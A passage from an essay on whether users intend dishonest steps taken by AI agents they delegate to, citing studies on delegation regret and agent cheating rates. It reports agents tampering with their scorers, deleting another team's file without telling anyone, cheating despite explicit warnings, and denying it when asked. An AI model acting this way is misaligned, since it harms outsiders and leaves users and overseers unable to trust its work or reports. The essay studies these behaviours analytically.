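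Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users about specific kinds of failure. The failures they considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. If they are right, users will often not know enough to accept or reject the steps that matter most.

Another collection, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* from Reward Hacking in the Wild, contains 3,607 incidents reported by users. A language model labelled 43% of them "overeagerness" and rated the harm in nearly four-fifths as negligible or minor. Nobody has verified the reports, but they suggest that agents often annoy people by doing more than those people wanted.

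Users can object to a step even when it works. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, call this "delegation regret", regret that an agent acted beyond what the user would have authorised, even though it made no mistake. They had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. When the task was to draft and send an email to a professor, students rated their trust in the agent at only 3.10 out of 5, and how much they wanted it to ask before acting at 4.65. Checking which version of an assignment to submit had higher stakes but didn't provoke the same reaction. The researchers think the email stood out because it couldn't be undone and somebody else would see it.

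A false declaration to an airline also reaches an outsider and may be hard to take back, so we might expect most users to want to see it first. The students' regret is weaker evidence about what they had authorised. The task was to draft *and send* the email, so an agent that sent it did what the task required, and the students regretted not getting to look it over first. People can regret steps they asked for, just as they can regret things they did themselves.

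The absence of regret is also weak evidence, since Ana can't regret a lie she never hears about. The researchers also chose the tasks, made up the documents and supplied a test email account, so the students weren't pursuing ends of their own. A student might well have felt more strongly about a real email to her own professor.

### How often agents cheat

Whether a user should have expected a dishonest step depends partly on how agents usually behave. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, publishes results from its own tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. As of early December 2026, that share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

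Some other models did much worse. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. The estimates are rough, and the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%.

"Cheating" here covers two different kinds of behavior. Sometimes an agent tampers with whatever scores its work. The user then doesn't get what she asked for, so the tampering isn't a means to her end, only a way of seeming to have achieved it. In other cases the agent gets the result but does something wrong in the process. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. This resembles the student fare, because the user gets what she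 wanted in a way that harms an outsider. The overall percentages combine both kinds, so they don't show how often an agent would lie to an airline.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the evaluation group METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at tasks from an early version of one benchmark.

Instructions also affect how often agents cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of 23 cybersecurity tasks. Telling them not to cheat, listing what was forbidden and warning that cheating meant failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still cheated under the strictest instructions, and for four the warnings made cheating worse. When an agent uses a means that its user has expressly ruled out, it would be perverse to say that the user chose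 that means by supplying the goal.

Asking the agent afterwards what it did may not help. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most of them wouldn't admit it when asked. If a user asks her agent whether it did anything improper and gets a false answer, she hasn't knowingly accepted what it did.

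Even a low rate of cheating adds up over many errands. Suppose Ana gives her agent 50 errands a year, and each carries an independent 0.8% chance of cheating. The chance that it cheats at least once is 1 − 0.992⁵⁰, or about 33%. At 4.1% per errand, the chance is about 88%. At that rate, she could be fairly sure that her agent will cheat at some point this year without believing that it will cheat on any particular errand. Broome's requirement doesn't apply to such a general expectation, but she could no longer say that she had no warning.

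### Leaving the means open on purpose

Suppose Ben and Carla give their agents the same instruction as Ana. Ana takes it for granted that her agent will be honest. Ben has never thought about whether his agent will be honest and wouldn't care. Carla has read that her agent tends to invent discounts, and she hopes it will invent one for her. She could tell it to claim the student fare, but she wants to be able to say she never asked for that.

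Nobody could tell from the instruction alone which of the three kinds of user gave it. The experiments suggest that all three exist, since some people in the die-roll studies wanted a dishonest result, and the students with OpenClaw wanted the agent to check with them first.

If Carla keeps her wording vague *so that* the agent will lie, the vagueness is a step in her plan. Like a user who turns off approvals to get a lie told, she intends the lie if people can intend what others do. But she might be vague only because she doesn't want to know how the agent gets her a good price. In that case she intends to stay ignorant and is willing for the agent to lie, but she isn't aiming at the lie, because a ticket bought honestly at the same price would suit her just as well.

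The agent could find out by asking whether it may claim discounts that Carla isn't entitled to. If she wants the lie, she has to say yes or risk the agent not telling it. If she only wants not to know, she might answer, "Just find me the best price." This is as vague as her first instruction, but a reasonable agent would take it as permission after such a question, so she could stay uncommitted only until she was asked.

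Carla's case also suggests that someone can intend a lie without authorising it. A human travel agent who knew nothing about her except her instruction would have no more authority to lie for her than for Ana. But Carla shouldn't be able to use the lack of authorisation as a defence, because her only reason for not giving permission was to hide what she wanted.

It isn't clear how many people are like Carla. In the second die-roll study, about half of people handed over the reporting, whichever method they had. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more would do so with training data or a dial. If people were looking for a way to cheat without saying so, these vaguer methods should have attracted more of them. Yet about 85% of those who used the dial cheated, or roughly four in ten of everyone offered it. Many of them probably delegated for some other reason and cheated when they saw the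 opportunity.

In a supplementary study, people chose an agent after seeing its past reports of die rolls, without having to give it instructions. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. Someone who chooses an agent this way can't say she didn't know what it was like, and if she picked it *because* it lies, that is strong evidence that she intends it to lie for her. Gray Swan publishes models' cheating rates partly to help businesses avoid risky models, but Carla could use the same list to find one. An agent that cheats a lot might well cheat her too, though.

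An experiment on deliberate vagueness would need a goal that the machine could reach honestly or dishonestly, and would need to ask people beforehand what they expected the machine to do. Halfway through, the researchers could reveal that the machine had been lying and let everyone rewrite their instructions. Someone like Ana would presumably forbid further lies, while someone like Ben might leave the instructions unchanged. Carla might prefer not to know about the lies, so the researchers could also let people pay a few cents to avoid being told.
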